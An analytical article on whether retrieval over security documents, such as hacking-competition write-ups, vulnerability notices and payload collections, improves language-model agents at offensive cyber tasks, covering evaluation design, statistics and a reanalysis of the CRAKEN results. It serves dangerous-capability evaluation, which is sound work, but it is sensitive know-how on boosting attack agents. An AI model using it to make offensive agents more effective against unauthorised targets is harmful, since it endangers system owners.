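# Does giving a language model security documents to search make it better at offensive cyber tasks?

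## What retrieval over security documents is, and why it might matter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model reference material to use during a task. Software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers or acts. In offensive security, which is the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, the corpus might consist of solved competition puzzles, testing manuals or public notices of software flaws.

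The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They distinguish parametric memory, the facts that training stores in a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), from non-parametric memory, the facts held in a text index outside the model. Their index was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages. A model works closed-book when it uses only its weights, with no documents or web search.

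On a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, the best RAG system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that answered without searching documents. The part of the RAG system that wrote the answers had only 400 million parameters. Because the two systems used different models, the gap does not isolate the effect of the documents. A fact-checking test in the same paper comes closer to isolating it. In that test, the same text generator classified 64.0% of claims correctly on its own and 72.5% with retrieval.

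These tasks suited retrieval because Wikipedia contained the answer or the evidence for most of them. An attack on a computer system takes a long series of actions, and a relevant passage may supply only one of the things the attacker needs. But another result from 2020 carries over easily. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index updates what the system can answer without retraining, which is attractive in security because new flaws are discovered every day.

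### From document to prompt

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, which begins with chunking, or cutting each document into passages. Small chunks match a narrow query better and fit more easily into the model's input, while large ones keep more of the surrounding explanation. Designers often let neighbouring chunks overlap slightly so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Security documents are hard to chunk because a procedure can run over several pages, and a cut in the wrong place separates a step from the condition under which it works.

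An embedding model, a separate neural network, then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so a query about "financial earnings" can find a passage about "quarterly revenue". When a query arrives, the system embeds it in the same space and looks for the nearest chunks. If E_q and E_p are the encoders for the query x and the passage d, a common measure of closeness is the dot product:

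sim(x, d) = E_q(x) · E_p(d)

The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) treats this step as the system's main decision because it determines which parts of the corpus the model receives. Many systems combine this step with keyword search, which probably helps when the query contains an exact version number or error message.

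Vector similarity is a rough guide to relevance, so some pipelines add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate passage together and scores the passage's relevance. The best passages, typically three to five, go into the prompt with the user's request.

In its original form the whole procedure has a compact description. For a query x, an output y and retrieved passages z:

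P(y | x) = Σ P_ret(z | x) · P_gen(y | x, z)

P_ret is the probability that the retriever selects a passage, and P_gen is the probability that the model produces the output given that passage. Current systems mostly put all the retrieved passages into one prompt and skip the weighted sum, but the two factors still explain how retrieval can fail. A useful document doesn't help if the search misses it or if reading it makes the model no more likely to act correctly.

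Searches often return irrelevant documents. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system for security agents, and a model judged only 43.8% of the retrieved documents relevant. If such a system performs poorly, the cause may be the search engine more than the documents.

### One lookup, or an agent that decides when to search

The simplest pipeline searches once, before the model begins to write. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions, and search can be one of those tools. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference as control over when, what and how to retrieve. An agent can try something, see it fail and search for the resulting error, which it couldn't have known to search for at the start.

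CRAKEN has a loop of this kind. One model plans the work and delegates tasks to others, and the system turns each task into search queries. Graders check whether the retrieved documents are relevant. The system writes a hint from the documents, and graders check whether the hint is faithful to them and answers the query. If the documents are irrelevant or the hint doesn't answer the query, the system rewrites the query and searches again, up to a fixed limit. The agent doing the task receives the finished hint.

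*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed pipeline with an agent on questions about finance, English grammar and general facts. It scored each system out of 100 on how well it placed relevant documents among its first ten results. When the agent could reword queries as it chose, it averaged 55.6, against 52.8 for a pipeline that always reworded them and 50.3 for plain search. Repeated searching was much less useful. The agent searched again in about 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents stayed the same when it did. In that part of the study, the agent scored 43.9, while a fixed pipeline with rewording and a reranker scored 49.5.

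I would not apply those figures directly to security work, because the agent in that experiment could only search or answer, whereas a security agent also runs commands between searches and gets new information from each command. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that an agent with a search tool will use it well.

### Competitions, penetration tests and published flaws

Much of the evidence on offensive skill comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The organisers set up a deliberately vulnerable system and hide a string of text, the flag, inside it. A player who recovers the flag has solved the challenge. This format appeals to evaluators because success is easy to check. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the competitions to the DEFCON conference in 1993. The usual categories include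 web applications, cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

Participants often publish write-ups that explain how they solved a challenge. Write-ups are plentiful, detailed and free, which makes them an obvious corpus for retrieval. Ji and colleagues gathered more than 10,000 from one website and kept roughly 1,100 that had enough text and a description of the problem.

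In a penetration test, which is closer to professional practice, a tester tries to get past the defences of a real system, within agreed limits, to find its weaknesses. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions, including one in which assessors work "using all available documentation", such as design documents, source code and manuals. Under that definition, human testers work open-book, so a closed-book test places a restriction on a model that professional testers don't face.

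Real, publicly known flaws usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier and a short description. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the description must include the type of vulnerability, the vendor and the affected code. Whoever reports the flaw may add details such as its expected impact or the route an attacker would take. Some researchers also publish a proof of concept, which is code or input that shows the flaw can be triggered.

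A one-day vulnerability is one that has been disclosed but not yet patched on the target. An attacker can read the description, but *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) notes that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions. The meaning of "zero-day" varies. NIST's *zero day attack* entry refers to a previously unknown vulnerability, while *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) uses the term for one unknown to whoever runs the system.

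"Zero-day" and "one-day" are also names for test conditions, which can be misleading. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, gives the agent a description of the vulnerability in its one-day setting but not in its zero-day setting. The flaws are public in both cases, so even in the zero-day setting, a flaw may appear in the model's training data.

### Method documents and target-specific documents

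Two documents about the same subject can help in very different ways. Suppose the task is to read a message in which every letter has been moved the same number of places along the alphabet. An encyclopedia article explains that E is the most common letter in English, so the most common letter in the message probably stands for E. This is a method document, because it describes a general technique and contains nothing about this message. The solver still has to count letters, make a guess and check it. A note recording that the letters of this message moved three places is target-specific, and a solver who has it only needs to shift the letters back.

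MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, makes a similar distinction between weaknesses and vulnerabilities. A weakness is an underlying condition that can occur in many products, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a specific product. A text about a weakness will usually be a method document, and a CVE description will be target-specific for anyone testing the product it covers.

Whether a document counts as a method document or an answer sheet depends on the task as well as the text. A write-up of last year's challenge is a method document for a model facing a new challenge, but it is close to an answer sheet if the test includes last year's challenge.

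| Document | What it contains | Relation to the test target |
|---|---|---|
| Competition write-up | How a participant solved one challenge | Method, unless that challenge is in the test |
| Penetration-testing guide | General procedures for examining a kind of system | Method |
| Vulnerability description | The type of flaw and the affected product | Target-specific when the target has that flaw |
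| Proof of concept | A demonstration that one flaw can be triggered | Target-specific when the target has that flaw |
| API (programming interface) documentation or tool manual | How to call or operate a piece of software | Method for the agent's own tools; target-specific if it covers the system under test |
| Threat report | How real attackers behaved in past incidents | Mostly method |

An average across these rows would be hard to interpret. A large gain from target-specific text might mean only that the model can follow directions, whereas a gain from method documents would be more surprising, because the model would have to recognise that a general technique applies to the specific case.

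### Two opposed expectations

One reason to expect documents to help a good deal is that models lack knowledge. Shao and colleagues attribute this to training data that stops at a cut-off date and to training on a vast general collection, which tends to blur specialised detail. A model cannot have learned about a flaw disclosed after the cut-off from its training data.

Documents might instead add little. Write-ups, manuals and CVE descriptions are public, so models have probably trained on most of the older ones already. Ji and colleagues found that models which did well on multiple-choice questions about CTF techniques did poorly when they had to match a technique to a situation. If the difficulty lies in using knowledge, as this suggests, more text of the same kind would not remove it.

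These two explanations lead to different predictions. If the obstacle is missing facts, most of the gains should come from documents that are newer than the model or too obscure for it to have learned. If the obstacle is applying facts, document uplift (the change in success rate when only the documents are added) should be small for most general texts, and a stronger model should help much more than the documents do.

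The two positions are partly compatible, though. Ji and colleagues responded to models' failure to apply what they know by building a retrieval system, reasoning that a model may use a fact better when it receives that fact at the right moment. Lewis and colleagues saw a hint of this in earlier experiments. When their system wrote the title of a Hemingway novel, the retrieved passages mattered for the first word, and the model could then finish the title from memory. Retrieval may work partly as a reminder, so a document could help even if the model had already trained on it. Their model was small and was writing trivia questions, so I would treat this as a possibility to test.

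Retrieved documents can also hurt performance. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) notes that a security agent uses retrieved text to decide which path to try and whether to persist with it. A passage about a similar but different system could mislead the agent and make it do worse than it would have without documents.

### Who needs the answer

Evaluators are the first who need to know whether documents help, because many tests of dangerous capability provide none, while an attacker can search the whole public web. If documents raise success rates substantially, a score measured without them understates the risk, possibly by enough to put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. If documents barely change the score, evaluators can put their effort into better scaffolds or longer runs.

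Developers of open-weight models need to know before release whether searchable security documents make a model better at offensive tasks, because once anyone can download the weights, they cannot stop a user from adding such documents. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the most harm an adversary could do with OpenAI's gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and trained the biology version of the model to use a web browser, because earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. A searchable collection of security documents costs far less than such a training run, so if it helps, many more people could benefit from it.

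People who publish vulnerabilities have to choose when to publish and how much detail to include. TechTarget reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, gives vendors up to 90 days to patch a typical flaw before disclosing it, and may cut that to seven days or less when criminals are already exploiting it. Researchers can also leave out the steps needed to reproduce an attack, but how much protection this gives depends on whether a model can work from the short description alone. Defenders read the same text. The CVE Program's *About CVE* page describes security staff using the records to coordinate and prioritise their work, so a vaguer notice is less useful to them too.

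## How to set up a fair comparison with and without documents

### Choosing the comparator

Whether documents help depends on what the model could already look up. An evaluator can compare against four baselines, and each gives a different measurement.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book model | What documents add to the model's own knowledge | Real attackers rarely work without the web |
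| Model with another fixed corpus | What one collection adds over another | The result depends on the search engine as well as the text |
| Agent with live web search | What a special collection adds to public text | The web changes between runs and may contain the solutions |
| Human with a search engine | What a model adds to a person's work | People differ widely, so the study needs many of them |

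A closed-book baseline is the natural place to start because it gives documents the most room to help. Adding a fixed corpus to an agent that can already browse may change nothing, even if the documents are excellent, because most of them are public and the agent can find the same text or an equivalent online. Finding no difference would then mean that the corpus is redundant for that agent, but the text could still be useful to a model that cannot browse. The corpus might help an agent that can browse if it held private material, or if it returned in one query what takes ten on the web.

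Letting a model control the search may also matter more than the texts it finds. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of how well models propose scientific hypotheses, gave 28 models, in a single prompt, the same papers their own agents had found earlier. The models did no better than with papers the researchers had chosen. Almost all the gain came from the process of searching, which the single prompt left out. Writing hypotheses is very different from security work, where one version number can decide the outcome. Still, an evaluator who pastes passages into a prompt may underestimate what an agent could do with a search tool.

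Studies with human participants measure how much a model helps a person, which is different from how much documents help a model. The best-developed examples come from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the control group could use search engines, databases and online textbooks, while firewalls blocked all known language-model tools, including the AI summaries in search results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to models were over 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for those with ordinary internet access. Such trials can be very small, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants. There is even less evidence from security. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one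 novice using an AI agent with 29 of the previous year's CTF contestants, and a study of one person cannot separate the tool's effect from the person's ability.

### Document uplift, model uplift and their interaction

Let S(m, D) be the success rate of model m with documents D, and S(m, none) its success rate without them. If m′ is a stronger model and the scaffold, tasks and budget stay the same, then:

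document uplift = S(m, D) − S(m, none)

model uplift = S(m′, none) − S(m, none)

interaction = [S(m′, D) − S(m′, none)] − [S(m, D) − S(m, none)]

The interaction is the document uplift for the stronger model minus the uplift for the weaker one. It is positive if the documents help the stronger model more, perhaps because applying a manual takes skill that the weaker model lacks, and negative if they help the stronger model less, perhaps because it already learned their contents in training.

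Measuring all three quantities takes four success rates, one for each combination of model and documents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, ran a design of this kind on 87 tasks, mostly outside security. Their documents were "skills", folders of instructions, reference files and sometimes scripts that an agent opens when it judges them relevant. Two of their models, both in the OpenHands scaffold, fill in the two-by-two table:

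| | No documents | With documents | Document uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 points |
| Difference between models | +17.8 points | +32.7 points | Interaction: +14.9 points |

An evaluator who tested only Flash Lite would have concluded that documents hardly matter. Other pairs of models show the opposite pattern. In the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points and the newer Opus 4.8 gained 8.4, though the 2.7-point difference could easily be noise. The average gain across 18 combinations of model and scaffold was 16.6 points. The gain on the seven cybersecurity tasks was 18.9 points, but seven tasks are too few to support a strong conclusion. Curated instructions are also easier to use than a large searchable corpus, so the design applies to retrieval better than the measured gains do.

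A model that already solves most tasks has little room to improve, which can make the interaction negative for an uninteresting reason. For this reason it helps to report the normalised gain too, which is the share of the remaining failures that documents remove:

g = [S(m, D) − S(m, none)] / [1 − S(m, none)]

By this measure, Flash Lite gained 4.9% and Pro 28.7%. Estimating the interaction takes more data than estimating either uplift because it combines four noisy measurements instead of two. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large as an uplift's.

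### Keeping everything else the same

The scaffold alone can change a score as much as the documents do. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.2% of the SkillsBench tasks in the Claude Code scaffold and 53.1% in OpenHands. Comparing a finished security tool that has retrieval with one that doesn't therefore shows very little about retrieval. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) ran several such tools on the same model, GPT-4o, each with its own stopping rules. PentestAgent, which has retrieval built in, succeeded in 3% of runs, while a plain step-by-step pipeline succeeded in 31%. This gap doesn't show that retrieval hurts, because the tools also differed in their prompts, their planning and the number of actions they could take.

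Holding the budget fixed is difficult because reading documents uses tokens and time. A cap on total tokens leaves an agent that reads documents with fewer tokens for the rest of the task, while a cap on commands doesn't limit how much it reads. Either cap can be reasonable if the evaluator chooses it beforehand and reports the tokens and time used in both conditions. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalyzed 7,554 SkillsBench runs and found that, in one batch, 9.0% of runs with skills timed out, compared with 7.1% of runs without them.

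Zhang and Long also found two problems that could easily recur in an evaluation of security documents. First, some of the "no-skill" runs still included documents, since four of six prompts extracted by the benchmark's maintainers listed 48 skills built into the scaffold. Second, in three tasks, the skill included information that the grader required but the task prompt left out. One of these tasks asked for a distance accurate to within 0.01 km, but only the skill named the map projection behind the reference answer. The average gain on the three tasks was 74.6 points, and removing them lowered the overall gain in their data from 18.7 to 16.1 points. Evaluators can avoid this second problem by putting every scoring rule in the prompt for both conditions.

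Task selection can also inflate a gain. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate good skills from bad ones, but it removes cases in which documents had no effect. An evaluator who wants an unbiased average should finalize the task list before running either condition.

The prompt's wording should also stay the same, apart from a line telling the agent that documents are available. When Yang and colleagues reworded their prompts without changing the meaning, scores moved by an average of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model that had to answer only from the retrieved passages was about six points less accurate than the same model without passages. When the passages were irrelevant, it abstained in all 147 runs, although it knew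 many of the answers, because the instruction stopped it from using its own knowledge. A fair prompt must therefore leave the model free to ignore the documents.

Evaluators should also record which documents the agent opens. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) logged a read only when the agent opened a file, and kept runs with no reads in its results. Dropping those runs would bias the comparison, because an agent may open documents mainly on tasks it finds difficult. Some of the study's control runs were older than its skill runs, so the provider may have changed the model in between. Alternating the two conditions over the same days reduces that risk.

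### Placebo documents

Adding documents makes the model's input longer, and length alone can lower performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though they could still find all the relevant information. Extra text may also improve a score without supplying any knowledge. *RAVENEA* (2025), a study of retrieval for questions about culture, raises this possibility and uses random characters and unrelated documents as controls.

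A placebo, P, is a set of irrelevant documents of the same length and format as D. It divides document uplift into two parts:

S(m, D) − S(m, none) = [S(m, D) − S(m, P)] + [S(m, P) − S(m, none)]

The difference in performance between a model given relevant documents (D) and one given irrelevant documents (P) is the effect of relevant content. The difference between P and no documents is the effect of having extra text to read.

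*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) measures both parts in a test where a model read proposed solutions to a mathematics problem before answering. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with no solutions. Relevant solutions did 4.5 points better than unrelated ones, with an interval from −1.8 to +11.8, so their total effect was a loss of about 12 points. The unrelated solutions served as a placebo and produced much of the same loss. Without them, readers could easily have concluded that the relevant solutions were misleading.

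However, the placebo in that test influenced the answers. More than half of the wrong answers given with it matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. An irrelevant CTF write-up that contains a flag could likewise lead an agent to submit that flag, so manuals for unrelated software are probably a safer placebo. The most closely matched placebo would differ from the real documents only in that its contents would not be true of the target. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) came close to this by labelling passages with shuffled section headings that matched the real ones in format, depth and length. Only the true headings improved search, and they did so on both collections tested.

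Chunk length also needs to be held constant. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), replacing confusingly similar passages with dissimilar ones recovered 4.5 points for one model when each passage had 50 words, but nothing when each had 80. Even if the corpora are matched, an agent that chooses its own searches may give up on a placebo corpus after one query and read much less than it would have read in the real one, so the logs need to record how much text the agent saw.

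### Repeated runs

An agent's success rate varies between runs of the same configuration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times in each configuration on 500 software-repair tasks. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different command and then a different outcome. Measurements on the XBOW benchmark of web-hacking challenges show that security agents vary too.

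Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation in their data, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes about two. Smaller task sets would need more runs.

Repeated runs also allow the evaluator to report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. If an agent solves a task in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

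pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks at pass@1 and 52.9% at pass@5. If documents only make an agent more reliable at tasks it would eventually have solved, they could raise pass@1 and leave pass@5 unchanged. That would help an attacker who gets a single chance before setting off an alarm a lot, but add little for one who can retry freely.

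A few runs per task are not enough to show which tasks documents helped or harmed. Zhang and Long report that identical skill files raised success on one task by 38.1 points in one batch and lowered it by 28.2 points in another. The two batches used different sets of models, but noise could explain much of the reversal. Zhang and Long estimate that three runs per condition in each of 18 configurations can reliably detect a loss on a single task only if it exceeds about 24 points.

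### Scoring by stage

Scoring each step of an attack separately shows where the agent got stuck, which a single pass or fail at the end does not. *PentestEval* scores the steps this way. Yang and colleagues built 12 vulnerable systems with 346 tasks and divided a penetration test into six stages. Fixed tools gather the initial information, and the model works on the other five stages. At each stage, it receives the output experts produced for the previous one, so an early mistake can't lower a later score.

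The table gives the averages for nine models. The last column is a conjecture about which documents might help.

| Stage | Average score | Documents that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 0.29 overlap with the experts' list | Vulnerability descriptions |
| Filtering out those that cannot apply | 0.55 overlap with the experts' selection | Clear statements of affected versions |
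| Deciding what to try next | 0.25 agreement with the experts' priorities | Guides to how weaknesses combine |
| Generating an exploit | 0.26 achieved the intended effect | Tool and API documentation |
| Revising it after an error | About 0.6 repaired | Probably few, since the error message guides the repair |

None of the nine models is newer than August 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method is not. The stages use different scales, so the lowest score doesn't necessarily show where documents would help most. Yang and colleagues got a better indication from a second experiment, in which they ran all the stages in sequence with GPT-4o and replaced the model's output with experts' answers, one stage after another. The original pipeline succeeded in 31% of runs. An expert list of weaknesses raised that to 50%, expert filtering to 53%, and expert decisions about what to try to 67%.

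The best a corpus can do at the weakness-gathering stage is supply a correct and complete list, so 19 points is roughly the most it could add to this pipeline by improving only that stage. The limit might be higher for a closed-book model, because this pipeline already used live web search at that stage. The step from 50% to 53% is one extra success in 36 runs and means very little. The last figure may be too low, because seven systems with three successes out of three and five more with at least one would give 72% or more.

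The individual errors also suggest what documents would need to contain. About half of the filtering mistakes came from misreading version ranges written in mathematical symbols, though the models handled the same ranges correctly in plain English. A corpus could contain the right fact in a form the model misreads. At the decision stage, telling the model the correct aim of each step doubled the average score from 0.25 to 0.50. But those aims came from the solution, so the experiment is more like giving the model a document about the specific target than giving it a general guide.

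CTF challenges can have partial scores too. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare an agent's steps with human solutions. Such a judge might reward an agent for repeating terms from a write-up it has just read. Final success should remain the main outcome, with partial scores to help explain it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs an agent on 200 tasks, once without documents and once with them. The agent solves 80 tasks without documents. With them, it solves 12 tasks it had failed and fails 8 it had solved, so its success rate rises from 40% to 42%.

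The standard test for such paired results is McNemar's, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) sets out for a comparison of two language models, uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. There are 20 of them here. If documents made no difference, each would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting 12 or more heads in 20 tosses:

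p = 2 × [C(20, 12) + C(20, 13) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.50

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. Now suppose that documents gain 15 tasks and lose 5:

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Rise | p | Approximate 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 2 points | 0.50 | −2.4 to +6.4 points |
| 15 | 5 | 5 points | 0.04 | +0.7 to +9.3 points |

The confidence intervals are more informative than the p-values. A 2-point rise in this experiment is compatible with anything from slight harm from the documents to a 6-point gain.

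The test treats the 200 tasks as independent. If each task is run five times, the evaluator should average the runs for each task and then compare the averages, because the 1,000 runs still cover only 200 tasks. Tasks that share a target are not independent either. The 346 tasks in *PentestEval* come from only 12 systems, so an analysis that treated them as independent would probably make the results look too certain.

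### Deciding what counts as meaningful

A difference is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce one this large when documents have no effect, and practically significant if it is large enough to affect a decision. If the invented experiment had 2,000 tasks, with 120 gained and 80 lost, the rise would still be 2 points, but p would be below 0.01. The documents would be no more useful than before, but the estimate would be more certain because it came from more tasks.

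Before seeing any results, the evaluator should therefore write down the smallest uplift that would matter. Five percentage points is a sensible default for a general capability test. It is larger than the average effect of rewording a prompt in *PentestEval*, and towards the upper end of the variation between single runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. If a model is 3 points below a safety threshold, this minimum should be 3 points or less.

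Once the margin is set, a workable rule is to call an uplift meaningful if the estimate reaches the margin and the 95% interval excludes zero, against both the closed-book condition and the placebo. The uplift is negligible if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, and unresolved otherwise. The invented 2-point rise is unresolved, since the true gain could exceed 5 points. With 800 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between −0.2 and +4.2 points, and the uplift would be negligible. The 5-point rise only just reaches the margin and would still need to beat the placebo, so it is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

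The evaluator should also name the main comparison in advance. Testing six kinds of document separately, each at the usual 5% level, gives about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if none of them works and the tests are independent. It also helps to report the gain from documents alongside the gain from moving to the next model on the same tasks, because a 5-point gain from documents looks substantial if the next model adds 4 points and minor if it adds 40.

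## Testing write-ups of hacking competitions as the document source

The closest thing to a controlled test of write-ups is CRAKEN, a retrieval system that Shao and colleagues built for security agents in 2025. It adds retrieval to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, and changes little else, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much the documents help.

In D-CIPHER, a planner breaks the work into tasks and delegates them to executors, which have a fuller set of tools and report back. Each time the planner delegates a task, CRAKEN runs its loop of searching, grading and rewriting, and gives the executor the resulting hint. If the loop reaches its limit without producing an acceptable hint, the executor gets no hint, so a run "with documents" can include tasks on which the agent received no help from them.

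The corpus held 1,298 write-ups from public collections. Shao and colleagues tested on NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 challenges from the CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023. They left every CSAW write-up out of the corpus, so the remaining documents should describe other challenges and count as method documents. Each run had a budget of $3.

| Model and version date | No documents | Write-ups | Change | Cost per solved challenge |
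|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 19.0% | 21.0% | +2.0 points | $0.52 to $0.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 17.5% | 18.5% | +1.0 | $0.63 to $0.82 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 10.5% | 11.5% | +1.0 | $0.22 to $0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 13.5% | 11.5% | −2.0 | $0.78 to $0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 3.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 | $1.19 to $0.54 |

Across the five models, the agents solved a total of 127 of 1,000 challenges without documents and 129 with them. Shao and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from retrieval, but the table gives little support for this. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o when neither had documents, but did less well against GPT-4o when both had them.

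A second version of CRAKEN did slightly better. It stores the write-ups as a graph that links items such as software and techniques by how they are related. A search returns connected parts of the graph along with ordinary text passages. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 22.0% of the challenges, the figure given in the paper's abstract.

### Is the two-point gain real?

The two-point gain on this benchmark amounts to four more challenges solved. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain is about −6 to +10 points.

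The runs used the same challenges, so a paired comparison is more precise. Shao and colleagues list the challenges each agent solved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine were solved only by the agent with write-ups and five only by the agent without them. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.42 for that split, and the interval for the difference narrows to about −2 to +6 points. That range includes both zero and gains above five points, so the result is unresolved at a five-point margin.

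The percentages by category exaggerate small changes. Success on web challenges tripled from 5.3% to 15.8%, but that is a rise from one to three solved out of 19. Cryptography fell from 15.4% to 11.5%. The graph version solved two more challenges overall than the standard version, but it solved three fewer in reverse engineering and five more elsewhere, so at least eight outcomes changed.

The 22.0% is also probably too high, because it is the best of six noisy results. Shao and colleagues tested six retrieval set-ups that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varying the corpus, the search method and when the agent received the hint. Two did better than the agent without documents and four did worse. The six averaged 18.2%, slightly below the 19.0% for no documents. Some of the set-ups were probably poor choices, so the average is not a fair estimate of what write-ups can do either.

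The baseline may be the least stable number. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 180 tasks from the same benchmark, again with about $3 per attempt. Given three attempts at each task, it solved 10.56% of them at least once, which is still 8.4 points below the 19.0% in the CRAKEN paper. The task sets differed because Lee and colleagues found missing or faulty files in 26 tasks, repaired some and dropped others. Still, the gap between these two measurements of the same agent is four times the retrieval gain, which is a reason to run each condition several times.

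Larger gains than CRAKEN's have also failed to hold up on this benchmark. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that D-CIPHER scored 5.5 points higher than an earlier agent, EnIGMA (19.0% against 13.5%), and attributes the gain to D-CIPHER's division of work among several agents. When Lee and colleagues ran both with three models, EnIGMA scored about four points higher.

The budget may have reduced the benefit of retrieval for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit the cost limit in 66% of its CRAKEN runs. If retrieval calls counted towards the $3, every search left less money for the attack. GPT-4o gave up in 62% of its runs, so it could probably afford the searches. Repeating the experiment with separate budgets for searching and attacking would show whether this matters.

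### Which documents, and who should read them

Shao and colleagues built two more collections to test what kind of text was useful. One held 4,656 programming tasks with code solutions, and the other held 135 payloads, compact pieces of attack code labelled with the vulnerability they exploit. The table shows the results for both collections and for the variations on the agent.

| What changed | Solved |
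|---|---|
| No documents | 19.0% |
| Write-ups, standard search | 21.0% |
| Write-ups, graph search | 22.0% |
| Code | 17.5% |
| Payloads | 16.0% |
| Write-ups, code and payloads combined | 15.5% |
| Write-ups, with retrieval feeding the planner | 17.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as agent, Haiku running the retrieval | 19.0% |
| Haiku as agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet running the retrieval | 13.5% |

It makes sense that write-ups outperformed payloads. A write-up explains why a step follows from what the player saw, and an agent needs that explanation to judge whether the step applies to a new challenge, while a payload contains only the step. The combined collection's last place among the corpora is more surprising, because it included every write-up that had produced the 21.0%. Code outnumbered write-ups in it by more than three to one, so the search may have returned code where a write-up would have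 helped.

General programming solutions also serve as a rough placebo, since they give the agent extra text that contains little about hacking. If we treat them as a placebo, the two-point gain combines a 1.5-point loss from having extra text and a 3.5-point gain from that text being about security. The split is approximate because good code examples may help an agent write its own scripts.

All these differences are small for a test of 200 challenges. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the largest gap between set-ups is 6.5 percentage points, and an unpaired confidence interval for even that gap includes zero.

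The system solved 17.0% of challenges when retrieval fed the planner, eight fewer challenges than when it fed the executors, though this difference may not hold up. The paper's explanation is that a plan is general and draws on what the model already knows, while an executor has a specific file or error in front of it and can search for something specific. A bad hint can also do more damage early on, because the planner may build the whole attack around the wrong technique, whereas an executor with a bad hint wastes one task.

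The runs with mixed models suggest that the quality of the retrieval model matters. When the smaller Haiku model did the searching and grading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell back to 19.0%, the same as its score without documents. When the roles were reversed, Haiku scored 13.5%, but there is no score for Haiku without documents, so the uplift is unknown.

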